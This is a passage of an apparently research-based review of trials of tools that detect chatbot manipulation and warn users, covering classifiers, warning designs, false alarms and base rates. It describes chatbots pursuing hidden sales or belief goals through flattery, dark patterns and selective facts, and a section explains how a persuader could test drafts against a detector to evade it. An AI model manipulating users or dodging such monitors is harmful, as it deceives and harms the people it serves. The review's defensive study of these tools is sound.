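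Even so, 0.59 is far above anything in the DISARM pilot, partly because it only measures whether the classifier detected that some dark pattern was present, whereas the DISARM classifier had to identify tactics and incentives. The manipulation was also easier to see. The two people who checked AI Watchdog's replies had an agreement score of 0.78, well above that of the two checkers in the DISARM pilot.

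The classifier's instructions also closely matched the script. For brand bias, the script told GPT-4o to describe one option warmly in two or three sentences and the other in exactly one plain sentence. The classifier was told to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other. A defender outside the laboratory will not have a description of the persuader's method, so the 80% accuracy is probably closer to an upper limit than to what users should expect from this classifier. A newer and larger model might well do better.

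### Why the wording is not enough

Better models will not remove every difficulty, because some of what makes a message manipulative is not in the message. PUPPET gives "Are you sure that's really what you want?" as an example of gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own perception, but a worried friend or a defender might ask the same question. "Leading researchers recommend this approach" is a fair reason if they do recommend it and the user can look it up. To judge such a sentence, a detector would need to know whether it is true, what the speaker wants and how it is likely to affect this listener.

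Emotional tone is also a poor guide to whether a dialogue is manipulative. Wang and colleagues used software to identify the main emotion in each dialogue and found a similar mix in manipulative and harmless ones, with joy and anger the most common in both. When they mapped the dialogues by similarity of meaning, the two kinds were intermingled. The dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo misjudged also resembled those it judged correctly, so developers had no obvious type of conversation to set aside as too difficult.

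Manipulation can also develop over many messages that would each pass inspection, as in the fund sale. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024), players of a quiz game could ask a language model for hints, knowing that some might mislead them. They accepted about a third of the misleading hints, and players who had seen a higher share of truthful hints were worse at spotting the misleading ones. A persuader could exploit this by answering honestly at first, then misleading the user on the question that matters. A detector would find nothing wrong with the early answers, even though they make the later deception harder for the user to spot.

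Wilczyński and colleagues propose a "Manipulation Fuse", a classifier that would monitor a language model's replies for manipulation. AI Watchdog's classifier checks each user message together with the chatbot's reply, one exchange at a time. SHIELD looks for manipulation by companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, and produces warnings. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, its developers evaluated it on artificial single-turn conversations. That is a weak test because companion chatbots usually influence people through attachment built up over weeks.

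When a chatbot manipulates a user by choosing which true facts to present, a detector has no false statements to find. In the Paris task, the chatbot recommended one of two real hotels, calling it "a boutique gem", although it cost more and had lower Google ratings than the other. A detector could flag that the chatbot praised one hotel more. If the chatbot had never mentioned the cheaper hotel, the conversation would have contained no imbalance to detect.

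A detector can correctly find a manipulative tactic in a conversation that did not change the user's beliefs. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which had a hidden incentive in some of the conversations. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then applied the prompts from four existing detection frameworks to the conversations and compared the verdicts with how far each person's belief had moved. The correlation with belief change was −0.022 for Wang and colleagues' prompt and 0.039 for a prompt designed to detect manipulation in court, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The only measure with a statistically reliable link to belief change was a general rating of persuasiveness, at 0.137.

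Shen and colleagues note that the detectors can still be useful despite this result, since their developers designed them to find manipulative language, not to predict its effect. A defender may also want to mention a crude attempt at manipulation that fails to sway the user. But the result suggests that a defender that ranks its warnings by the number of tactics it finds will often emphasise the wrong conversations.

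Asking a language model to predict the belief change directly worked somewhat better. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.46 and were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for every person would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the size of the average change. The model's predictions were somewhat informative, but hardly enough to tell an individual user that they were being misled.

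### Looking beyond the wording

Alternatively, software can compare the persuader's answer with one from a system that has nothing to sell, as Chandler's TruthBot does. In a simple version of this idea, DISARM ends its summary with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done.

Comparing one system's answer with another's only helps if the second system has the missing fact. A public model may have information about hotel prices but not about a broker's private fee schedule. Answers can also differ for innocent reasons, as when a specialist correctly recommends a fund that a general assistant has no information about. On contested questions, it is often unclear what a neutral answer would be.

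A defender can also track the conversation as a whole. DISARM's summary shows what share of replies used a tactic, which tactics were used, and how many replies served each hidden incentive. When the user opens the explanation of one reply, the interface highlights every other reply that applied the same kind of pressure. This would help with a gradual pitch like the broker's.

People may also find a persuader's aim easier to recognise than its tactics. Shen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.47 on a kappa-like measure of agreement when they named tactics, but 0.80 when they rated how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive. The second figure comes from just 17 conversations, and the annotators probably knew which incentive to look for. Still, it suggests that developers might do better to design detectors that identify where a conversation is heading than ones that label the tactic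 in each line.

One weakness of tracking is that errors add up. AI Watchdog's classifier flagged about a quarter of neutral replies, so an honest conversation of 28 replies would collect about seven flags, and a user who saw them would reasonably conclude that something was wrong. A running total means little unless the defender also shows how many flags an honest conversation of that length would usually get. Tracking also fails when the persuader spreads its pitch over several apps or accounts and the defender can see only one of them.

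The most reliable of these methods is checking claims against sources. Software can look up, for example, whether the cheaper hotel has a better rating. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe earlier devices that did something similar for speech, including one that checked facts live and alerted the wearer by touch. They also cite a study in which such monitoring helped people tell true claims from false ones, but steered them away from accurate information when the monitor was wrong.

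Fact-checking misses what a persuader leaves out, and it does little to test predictions ("this sector will recover") or claims about private experience ("most of my clients sleep better"). Its results also depend on the source. Software that checks a broker's claim against the broker's own website will probably find the claim correct.

### When the persuader adapts

Detection becomes harder if the persuader knows that a defender may be listening. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open-weight classifier partly so that a later version could run on the user's device and keep conversations private. But a persuader could download the same model, copy the definitions from the paper and test each draft message until one passes. The developers could make this harder by keeping the classifier secret, but then outsiders could not check how well it worked.

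Secrecy would not help for long, because users react to flags. If the user suddenly asks about fees after the fourth message, the persuader can infer that something prompted the question and change its approach. The persuader in the DISARM study already did some of this. Smith and colleagues told it to back off when the user resisted, drop any tactic after three uses, and avoid pursuing the same incentive in consecutive replies. They wanted to make it less predictable to users, but the same rules would also hinder a detector that looks for repetition.

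A persuader might also lose little influence by rewording a message to avoid detection. Sabour and colleagues' chatbot gained no advantage from a catalogue of tactics, and Shen and colleagues found almost no connection between detected tactics and belief change. If the listed tactics add so little, a persuader can drop them and lose few sales, and users would keep buying the wrong fund while the software detected nothing.

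However the broker's chatbot phrases its messages, it has to recommend the fund at some point. A defender that then compares the fund with the alternatives does not need to have spotted any manipulative tactic. The chatbot could make this comparison harder by discussing several funds that all belong to the broker, or by recommending a "free consultation" and leaving the sale to a human colleague on the telephone, where the defender may not be monitoring the call.

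## Warning users during a conversation: what the trials found

A detector's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether its warnings help, because users may ignore a correct warning, and even a mediocre detector may make people stop and think. To measure the effect of warnings, researchers have to let people talk to a manipulative chatbot, warn some of them, and compare what they go on to decide or believe. Three teams published such trials in 2026. In each trial, at least one kind of warning made people harder to steer, but the reason is much less clear.

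### Private advice on four decisions

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited the 120 people in their trial through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant made four decisions after talking to an AI adviser: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant, whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board, and which of three funds to buy. In two of the four, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal. It might push the weaker candidate, for example, or ask for access to all the user's personal files in order to build a simple website. The other two advisers were honest, so that participants would not assume every adviser was trying to trick them.

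Some participants had a warden in all four conversations and the rest had none. After each message from the adviser, the warden either stayed silent or sent a private note of two or three sentences that gave a risk level and one concrete suggestion. The warden ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the persuader's Gemini 3 Flash. A persuader succeeded if the participant's decision matched its hidden goal.

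Across the four decisions, the persuader's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%, while honest advisers lost much less influence. The persuader did not cause all of the remaining 30.4%, because some people choose a bold strategy or an expensive fund without any encouragement. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for hiring. Each participant met a persuader in only two of the four decisions, so each figure compares roughly 30 people with a warden to roughly 30 without one. The hiring result is not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain it.

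The warden often acted as a second adviser as well as warning the user. In one note in the investment scenario, it wrote that the broker kept pushing its fund against the user's sound arithmetic, and advised the user to "stick to your calculations on Expected Value". In the file access scenario, it explained that a website project doesn't need every personal file. Its advice was right in both cases. The hiring scenario was harder to advise on, because no calculation can show which of two people will do a job better. In one note there, the warden accused the persuader of fear-mongering and of failing to provide evidence, which may be true but doesn't settle whom to hire. This could explain the smaller effect there, though four scenarios are too few to be confident.

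Participants who had a warden rated it, on a scale from 1 to 5, at 3.9 for trust, 4.0 for being understandable and predictable, and 3.8 for reliability and competence. They answered before the researchers explained the study, so they could not know how often the warden had been right. The ratings show that people are willing to accept such a system, but are weak evidence of whether they should accept it.

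### A dog that barks

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared several ways of warning people. In their trip-planning and presentation tasks, each of the 150 participants encountered ten scripted dark patterns and made a choice after each one, such as picking a hotel or accepting a suggestion. The researchers measured compliance as the share of these choices in which participants took the option the chatbot favoured. Participants could also click an icon to report any message they thought was manipulative.

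The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30. Two groups received prebunking, a briefing on the five dark patterns before they started, and one of these groups also had to write a manipulative message. Two other groups saw the cartoon dog bark whenever the classifier detected a dark pattern. They then saw a note with the name of the suspected pattern and a question about the exchange, but no recommended option. One of these groups could dismiss the note, while the other had to type a reply before the chat would continue, a form of cognitive forcing.

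| Help received | Compliance | Manipulative replies reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced compliance, although the researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would protect people best. They suggest that composing a reply may use up the attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, or lead them to rationalise a choice they were already inclined to make, but they measured neither. Fatigue is another possibility. Judging by the classifier's average error counts, each person received about 13 warnings from the cartoon dog, and having to reply to each one would make many people want to finish quickly.

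Compliance in the two prebunking groups was about 12 points lower than with no help, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. With 30 people in each group, a trial can easily miss a real benefit of that size, so this result doesn't show that prebunking and cognitive forcing don't work. One statement in the paper, that compliance in these groups stayed "at control levels", is too strong. The trial also doesn't show that requiring a written reply made things worse, because the group that had to write replies did not differ significantly from the group that could dismiss the warning.

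The hotel choice gives the clearest evidence that the dismissable warning helped. Half of the people without help (15) picked the hotel that cost more and had lower ratings, compared with 13% of those who saw the warning (four). Anyone could check the prices and ratings, but many of the other choices are harder to score. After a compliment, for instance, the chatbot made one suggestion, which the participant accepted or declined. A suggestion can be sensible even if it comes with flattery, so accepting it isn't necessarily a mistake. The compliance rate also leaves out choices that followed neutral replies, so it cannot show whether the warnings made people more careful about manipulation or just less inclined to agree with the chatbot.

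### Labels on the persuader's messages

The third and largest trial tested Smith and colleagues' DISARM interface. Each of the 488 participants rated how true eight statements were on a scale from 0 to 100, then picked a related topic to discuss with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to steer them toward a harmful belief without revealing that it had an aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages and then rated the statement again. All of them talked to the same manipulative chatbot, and 238 of them had DISARM.

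For those 238, the first three exchanges looked ordinary. Then a notice appeared in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial introduced three features:

- A tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used: emotional, cognitive or social.
- A scan, which the user could open, highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be affecting the reader, and identified the hidden incentive it might serve.
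- A summary of the whole conversation shrank to a small button after the tutorial, and the button wiggled when there was something new.

The researchers based this layout on interviews with 12 people who tried an early version. The interviewees rarely used a detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat, and some found it overwhelming, so the researchers replaced it with the summary. The interviewees also lost interest in the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler.

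Without DISARM, participants moved an average of 15.3 points toward the harmful belief. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Results varied widely within each group, so the 12-point difference is half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average. If the results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with DISARM would have shifted less than a randomly chosen person without it about 64% of the time. The warnings helped substantially on average but left many people unprotected.

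The 78% figure is less reliable than the 12-point difference. The researchers offered participants topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again, whatever happens in between. Some of the change in both groups may therefore be unrelated to the chatbot. This would alter the percentage but barely affect the difference between the groups.

People's confidence in their views rose by about 11 points, whether or not they had just learned that their adviser was manipulating them. Perhaps discussing any topic for ten minutes makes people feel better informed about it. Arguing with the chatbot may also have strengthened some people's original views.

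The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages from the DISARM group by how the user responded. (A message could fall into more than one category.)

| Response | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Going along with the chatbot | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
| Arguing with its claims | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
| Changing how it answered, or refusing a request | 24.0% | "could you stop pushing the paid apps" |
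| Expressing a feeling, such as disbelief | 7.0% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" |
| Challenging its motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

People challenged the chatbot's statements roughly six times as often as its motives, even though DISARM was showing them those motives. This seems reasonable, because someone who wants advice about money gains little from accusing a chatbot and can ask it to justify a recommendation without first proving bad faith.

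Participants who went along more often also moved further toward the harmful belief, with a correlation of 0.28. Smith and colleagues do not conclude that arguing back protects people, since those who were hard to persuade would probably have argued more anyway. They also did not analyse the messages of people without DISARM, who may have pushed back just as often. The message total must include messages sent before the notice appeared, because it averages about eight per person and nobody could send more than seven after the third reply. Some of the people in the first row of the table had not yet received any warning.

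### Comparing the three trials

The design of the trials makes it meaningless to rank the defenders by how much they reduced the persuader's effect. The reduction was 78% for DISARM, 54% for the warden and 25% for AI Watchdog.

| | Warden | AI Watchdog | DISARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | Pursued one hidden goal in each decision | Used ten dark patterns on a schedule | Steered toward a harmful belief |
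| How the defender detected manipulation | A language model read the chat | A classifier read each exchange | It read the persuader's plan |
| What it showed | Private notes with advice | A barking dog, the pattern's name and a question | A notice, tags, explanations and a summary |
| Outcome | Choosing the persuader's option | Choosing the chatbot's favoured option | Change in a belief, from 0 to 100 |
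| Without the defender | 65.4% | 71.7% | 15.3 points |
| With the defender | 30.4% | 53.7% | 3.3 points |

The trials measured different outcomes. A perfect defender could reduce the average shift in belief to zero, because a belief can stay exactly where it was. But a defender that removed all manipulation from the Paris task would still leave compliance well above zero, because some people would pick the persuader's option on its merits. It would therefore show a smaller percentage reduction than an equally good defender in the DISARM trial. The decisions also differed in how much they seemed to matter. Even in an experiment, sharing all of one's personal files sounds more alarming than accepting a restaurant suggestion for an imaginary holiday.

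DISARM also had the advantage of being able to read the persuader's plan, which made its detection close to perfect. The warden and AI Watchdog had to infer manipulation from the text and made mistakes. Their smaller percentages are more relevant to whether such systems could work outside the laboratory.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

AI Watchdog's results don't fit well with the theory that warnings help people resist manipulation by making them notice it. The dismissable warning reduced compliance but did not lead people to report more manipulative messages, and 80% of all participants reported none. When participants later rated how present dark patterns had been, on a scale from 1 to 7, those who had seen the dismissable warning averaged 3.12, and those with no help averaged 3.51. The difference was not significant, and it gives no sign that the warning made people more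 aware.

The low number of reports is weak evidence by itself. Clicking the icon was optional and earned participants nothing, and those with a barking dog beside the chat may have felt that the dog was already doing the job. The awareness ratings are harder to explain away, because everybody had to answer and the dog had been naming dark patterns for half an hour. Some participants may have decided that the dog was wrong, and it did bark at about a quarter of the neutral replies. But participants who disbelieved a warning could still have looked more closely at the next hotel.

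People can also recognise manipulation and still give in to it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which shoppers noticed that an assistant was steering them but often chose the product it promoted anyway. In their own trial, participants were most likely to report replies in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories, but they accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with such claims. They accepted suggestions most often, 77% of the time, when the chatbot flattered them, and they reported the flattery only 4% of the time.

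Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on flattery, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users and validates them even when they are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as reasonable. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this could harm their relationships and well-being. Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. Neither significantly changed how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

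The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The changes in perception were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 of a standard deviation. The banners also reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 or 0.09, with uncertainty extending to about 0.20. These results are inconclusive under the rule the researchers set in advance for concluding that a banner had no meaningful effect. A banner could have a small benefit that the experiment failed to detect, but it clearly did not free people from the chatbot's influence.

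Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works mainly by making people feel understood, and the banners left that feeling intact. People can enjoy a compliment even when they know it is insincere. The chatbot was also telling people what they already wanted to believe, that they had behaved well, and doubting a source does little to change an opinion people already hold.

Smith and colleagues found a milder version of the gap. DISARM lowered people's ratings of how ethical (d = 0.85) and well-intentioned (d = 0.84) the chatbot was, but had a smaller effect on whether they planned to act on its advice (d = 0.52). People may still have resisted the manipulation, since a manipulative adviser can give some useful advice and it is sensible to follow only that part.

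These results are a reason for tests of a defender to measure what people decide. Surveying users about whether they had noticed manipulation would not have revealed AI Watchdog's benefit, and it would have made the sycophancy banners look more effective than they were.

### What part of a warning does the work

Wachowiak and colleagues say they do not know why their warden helped. Its presence alone may have made participants more careful, any alert might have had the same effect regardless of its content, or the specific advice might have mattered. If making users generally suspicious is enough, a printed warning beside the screen could replace the software.

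An appendix to their paper supports the view that a warning's content matters. The researchers replaced the human participants with language models and compared the normal warden with one that could only send a fixed, unexplained notice of risk. The persuader's success rate was 23 percentage points lower with the normal warden's full messages than with the fixed notice. Simply telling the participant models to look out for manipulation also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

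This is indirect evidence about people. The researchers found that language models followed the warden's advice extremely closely, more so than the human participants did in most scenarios. A system that tends to follow recommendations will gain more from a note that includes one than from a bare notice. A person might become just as cautious after reading the bare notice, or might ignore both.

Two larger experiments with people tested warnings that required no detection. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) recruited 3,208 Americans to discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Before the chat, some participants read a short text explaining that chatbots can sound confident without being balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.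 Across both experiments, this warning cut the change in people's attitudes by about 46% and did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI.

In the second study, another group read the same text and also learned which position the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced the attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. The difference was far from statistically significant, so people who already suspected a motive seem to have gained little from knowing what it was. But the estimates have margins of error of more than three points either way, so it is quite possible that the specific warning has a modest advantage.

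To be effective, a warning has to contain something the user does not already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report an experiment in which 1,500 British adults chatted with a persuasive bot about a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no difference, with a rise of 13.1 points. Almost everyone already knew this, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. A third group saw the same label along with the bot's instructions, including the instruction to conceal that it was trying to persuade them, and support in that group rose by 6.3 points.

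Together, the two experiments suggest that people become harder to persuade once they learn that a chatbot may have an aim of its own, and that telling them more adds little. A warning paragraph that anyone could paste above a chat window without seeing the conversation cut political persuasion by nearly half, while the warden, which read every message, reduced the persuader's success by 54%. These outcomes differ too much to compare directly, but developers of defensive assistants should at least have to show that their assistants work better than the warning paragraph.

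General warnings seem to do less when someone is choosing a product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a large experiment in which a chatbot promoted certain books to shoppers. One group received an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label next to each one. The researchers concluded that such disclosures appear insufficient. Even when they explained the chatbot's persuasive intent afterwards, the share of people who kept their chosen book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Many may have liked the book. If a promoted product is only slightly worse than the alternatives, people have little to regret, and suspecting the persuader's motives doesn't tell them which product would have been better.

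Specific warnings are most likely to help in cases like the fund sale, where a user who knows that the chatbot may be biased still has to discover the fund's high fee unless the warning mentions it. Political questions rarely depend on a single missing fact, so a general warning may help about as much as a detailed one. This would reconcile the warden appendix with Orchinik and Rand's result, but it is a guess until someone tests both kinds of warning on both kinds of question.

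AI Watchdog's prebunking groups come closest to such a test. Compliance was about 60% among users briefed beforehand and 53.7% among those who received well-timed warnings during the conversation. If those figures are accurate, the briefing reduced compliance by roughly two-thirds as much as the live warnings did. But the groups were too small to show whether the live warnings worked better.

A more decisive trial would give one group a general warning before the chat, a second group the defender's real notes, and a third group alerts at random moments with no explanation. None of the three trials included random alerts. If random alerts worked as well as real ones, the defender's ability to detect manipulation would not be contributing to the result. The trial would also need honest advisers. Every chatbot in both political experiments was a persuader, so a warning that made people doubt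 everyone would have looked very effective.

### Outside the experiment

Nobody appears to have repeated any of the three trials yet, and all three share limits that a repeat with the same design would not remove. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, who are used to reading instructions on a screen and may have read the warnings more carefully than people do at home. But they also had less reason to act on a warning, because they had no savings or friendships at stake. These biases would affect the results in opposite ways, and we can't tell which is stronger. Older people, who are among those who most need protection, were also scarce. Only 14 of the 488 participants in the DISARM trial were over 65, and the average age in the warden trial was about 30.

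The persuaders had explicit instructions to steer or manipulate. Smith and colleagues also chose the eight statements that had produced the largest belief shifts in earlier research, to make an effect easier to detect. A commercial chatbot that learned to flatter users during training may be less forceful and harder to describe in a warning.

Every trial ended after one sitting, with no follow-up, so we do not know whether the protection lasts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a chatbot's effect on political attitudes sometimes persists for weeks, and only a follow-up could show whether a warning still makes a difference by then. For a purchase, protection matters at the moment of decision. The greater worry is that people get used to warnings. Participants were new to these systems and used them for well under an hour. Someone who has received 13 warnings a day for months will probably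 have stopped paying attention to them.

The DISARM trial also required people to send at least seven messages, and the other two trials had conversations of fixed or nearly fixed length. Outside a trial, a person who learns that an adviser is manipulating them can close the chat, which is often the best response. Warnings do not necessarily lead people to leave, however. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants could stop after two messages, yet those who had read the bot's instructions wrote an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 for those who had not.

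Smith and colleagues worry that an interface that alerts users to manipulation could also reassure them that it is safe to keep talking. They call such an interface a "protective honeypot." Someone who would have walked away from a pushy broker might stay because the assistant is watching. They suggest that the assistant should sometimes recommend leaving the conversation, and that future trials should let participants leave and should record when they do.

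## False alarms, misses and the trust given to unflagged messages

Manipulation was common in the trials. Half of the advisers in the warden trial had a hidden goal, and so did every chatbot in the DISARM trial. Most everyday messages are probably honest, so any one flag is less likely to be right, even if the defender works as well as it did in the laboratory.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a user receives 1,000 messages and 20 of them are manipulative. The defender flags 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

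| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are correct. The defender rarely flags an honest message, but honest messages outnumber manipulative ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate still produces many false alarms. If the share of manipulative messages (the base rate) were 50% instead of 2%, about 95% of the same defender's flags would be correct.

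Researchers usually test detectors on material that contains plenty of manipulation, so the results look better than users should expect. In the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, ten of every 28 replies were scripted to contain a dark pattern, and about 66% of AI Watchdog's flags matched the script. If 2% of replies contained a dark pattern and the error rates stayed the same, only about 7% of its flags would be right.

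The real base rate is hard to estimate and must vary widely. It is surely higher among strangers offering investments than among the user's relatives, so a defender should need less evidence to flag the stranger.

### When a flag is worth raising

A defender can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. People keep smoke alarms that respond mainly to burnt toast, because a false alarm costs little and a missed fire costs a great deal. The same reasoning gives a rule for when to flag. Let p be the probability that a message is manipulative, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the message has an average cost of (1 − p) × F, because the flag does harm only if the message is honest. Staying silent has an average cost of p × M. Flagging is the better choice when silence would cost more, which works out to:

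p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, the defender should flag only messages that are more likely than not to be manipulative. If a miss does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The 67 flags in the example are worthwhile as a group if a miss does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm (49 false alarms divided by 18 correct flags).

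In the fund sale, the user would lose a few minutes comparing fees after a false alarm but could lose thousands of pounds after a miss, so the defender should flag even a weak suspicion. It should be much surer before it comments on a restaurant suggestion. Wrongly blocking a payment does more harm than showing a mistaken note, so the threshold for blocking should also be higher.

The rule is easy to misapply. M should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented, which is close to zero if the user ignores flags. And p has to be the actual share of messages with a given score that are manipulative. If developers tuned a classifier on equal numbers of manipulative and honest messages, it might score a message at 95% when, at a base rate of 2%, only about 27% of such messages are manipulative. A developer who put the raw score into the formula would flag far too many messages.

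### What the warden cost in honest conversations

Wachowiak and colleagues measured false alarms by their effect on decisions. When the adviser was honest, participants with a warden made the choice that suited the task, such as hiring the stronger candidate, 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. With roughly 120 honest conversations in each group, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this drop could be due to chance. But in the researchers' much larger simulations, which used language models in place of the participants, the drop was 14.8 points and clearly not due to chance.

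The losses were largest in hiring and investment. A good adviser on hiring discusses each candidate's weaknesses, and the warden too often flagged this as steering. In one conversation, an honest adviser raised doubts about a candidate just after the participant had said they preferred him, and the warden described this as "aiming to unseat your decision". A manipulative adviser might well raise doubts at that point, but so might a conscientious colleague who had noticed a problem.

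In the investment scenario, the honest adviser recommended the fund with the best expected return, the average result weighted by how likely each outcome is. The warden presented this emphasis as possibly manipulative and encouraged some users who were already inclined to avoid the worst case. Its warnings used much the same wording whether they were right or wrong. It warned one participant that a manipulative adviser was "persistently pushing" the Harbor fund, and another that an honest adviser was "consistently emphasizing" the Anchor fund. Both descriptions were fair, but Anchor was the better fund. Because both advisers were persistent, the warden had to work out which fund was best to tell them apart.

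The other two scenarios were less worrying. Users with a warden were less willing to give an honest coding assistant access to a folder it needed, but they typically offered to upload the specific files or paste the text, which is a sensible precaution. In the board pitch, users with a warden chose the better strategy more often even when the adviser was honest.

Wachowiak and colleagues had tried to prevent false alarms by instructing the warden to stay silent about routine requests and speculative concerns, and by explaining that false positives would annoy the user. Written instructions evidently aren't enough, and the researchers plan to improve the prompts or train dedicated models. The choice of model also matters. In the simulations, two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B, gave the best balance between stopping manipulators and leaving honest advisers alone.

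Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. It reduced the persuader's success by 35.0 points in manipulative conversations and the honest adviser's by 8.6 points in the rest. If a successful manipulation and a false alarm that changes someone's decision do equal harm, the benefit and harm balance when the share of manipulative conversations is 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0), or about 20%. If a successful manipulation does ten times as much harm, that share falls to 8.6 / (8.6 + 350), or about 2.4%.

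These break-even points are rough. Given the margin of error on the 8.6 points, the break-even point for equal harms could be anywhere from near zero to about a third, and the simulation's figures put it at 40%. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to the warden in the same way if manipulation were rare, but a user who had seen 20 false alarms in a row probably wouldn't. Users could, however, switch the warden on when talking to a broker and leave it off when asking for a recipe, so that a larger share of the conversations it checks would be manipulative.

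### Trust in unflagged messages

Flags may also change how people read unflagged messages. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 political news headlines, half of them true and half fabricated. One group saw no labels. For the other, six of the 12 false headlines carried the label Facebook was using at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 100, the label lowered the rated accuracy of the headlines that carried it by about 3.2 points. It also raised the ratings of all the unlabelled headlines, true or false, by about 1.1 points, a rise known as the implied truth effect.

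The effects were larger in a second experiment, which used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would share each headline. The researchers told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. In the group that saw the stamps, 12 of the 16 false headlines had one.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
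| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The table shows the share of headlines that participants would consider sharing. With "FALSE" stamps alone, 38% of participants said afterwards they thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. This fell to 16% in the third group, where most of the true headlines had a "TRUE" stamp, and the extra willingness to share unstamped headlines disappeared.

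Pennycook and colleagues also showed mathematically that a perfectly rational reader would trust unlabelled headlines more. In the second experiment, half of the headlines were false, but only four of the 20 unlabelled ones were false. People were right to trust those 20 more, but that trust also made them more willing to share the four false ones.

Before the defender checks anything, each of the 1,000 messages has a 2% chance of being manipulative. Only two of the 933 unflagged messages, about 0.2%, are manipulative, so the user is justified in trusting an unflagged message somewhat more than an unchecked one.

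Trusting a message more because it has no flag isn't justified when the defender hasn't checked it. If the defender has access to the user's email but not a messaging app, an unflagged message in the app still has a 2% chance of being manipulative, ten times that of an unflagged email. The extra trust is also unjustified when persuaders test their drafts against the defender. If all 20 manipulative messages get through, they make up 2.1% of the 951 unflagged messages, slightly above the 2% rate with no defender.

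In both experiments, the implied truth effect was roughly a third as large as the effect of the warnings. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that warnings would increase overall belief in fake news if fact-checkers labelled fewer than about a third of the false headlines. The averages from their first experiment give a threshold nearer a quarter. A defender that catches 90% of manipulation is well above either threshold, but one that catches crude scams and misses most undisclosed fees might fall below them, and its users would then trust the sales pitches it can't detect more than they would without it.

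These results may not fully apply to conversations, because each headline came with its own source, while all the messages in a chat come from the same persuader. A flag on one message may therefore make the user suspicious of the rest, as DISARM's users were when they rated the chatbot less ethical, and this would counteract the implied truth effect within a chat. The effect is more likely to be a problem when a whole conversation passes without a flag and the user concludes that the adviser is honest. It could be stronger there than with news, because readers know that fact-checkers can't examine every story, whereas an always-on defender appears to check everything. Users may also assume that an unflagged claim is true, even though the defender only looked for manipulation. None of the three defender trials reported whether people trusted unflagged messages more than they would have without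 a defender.

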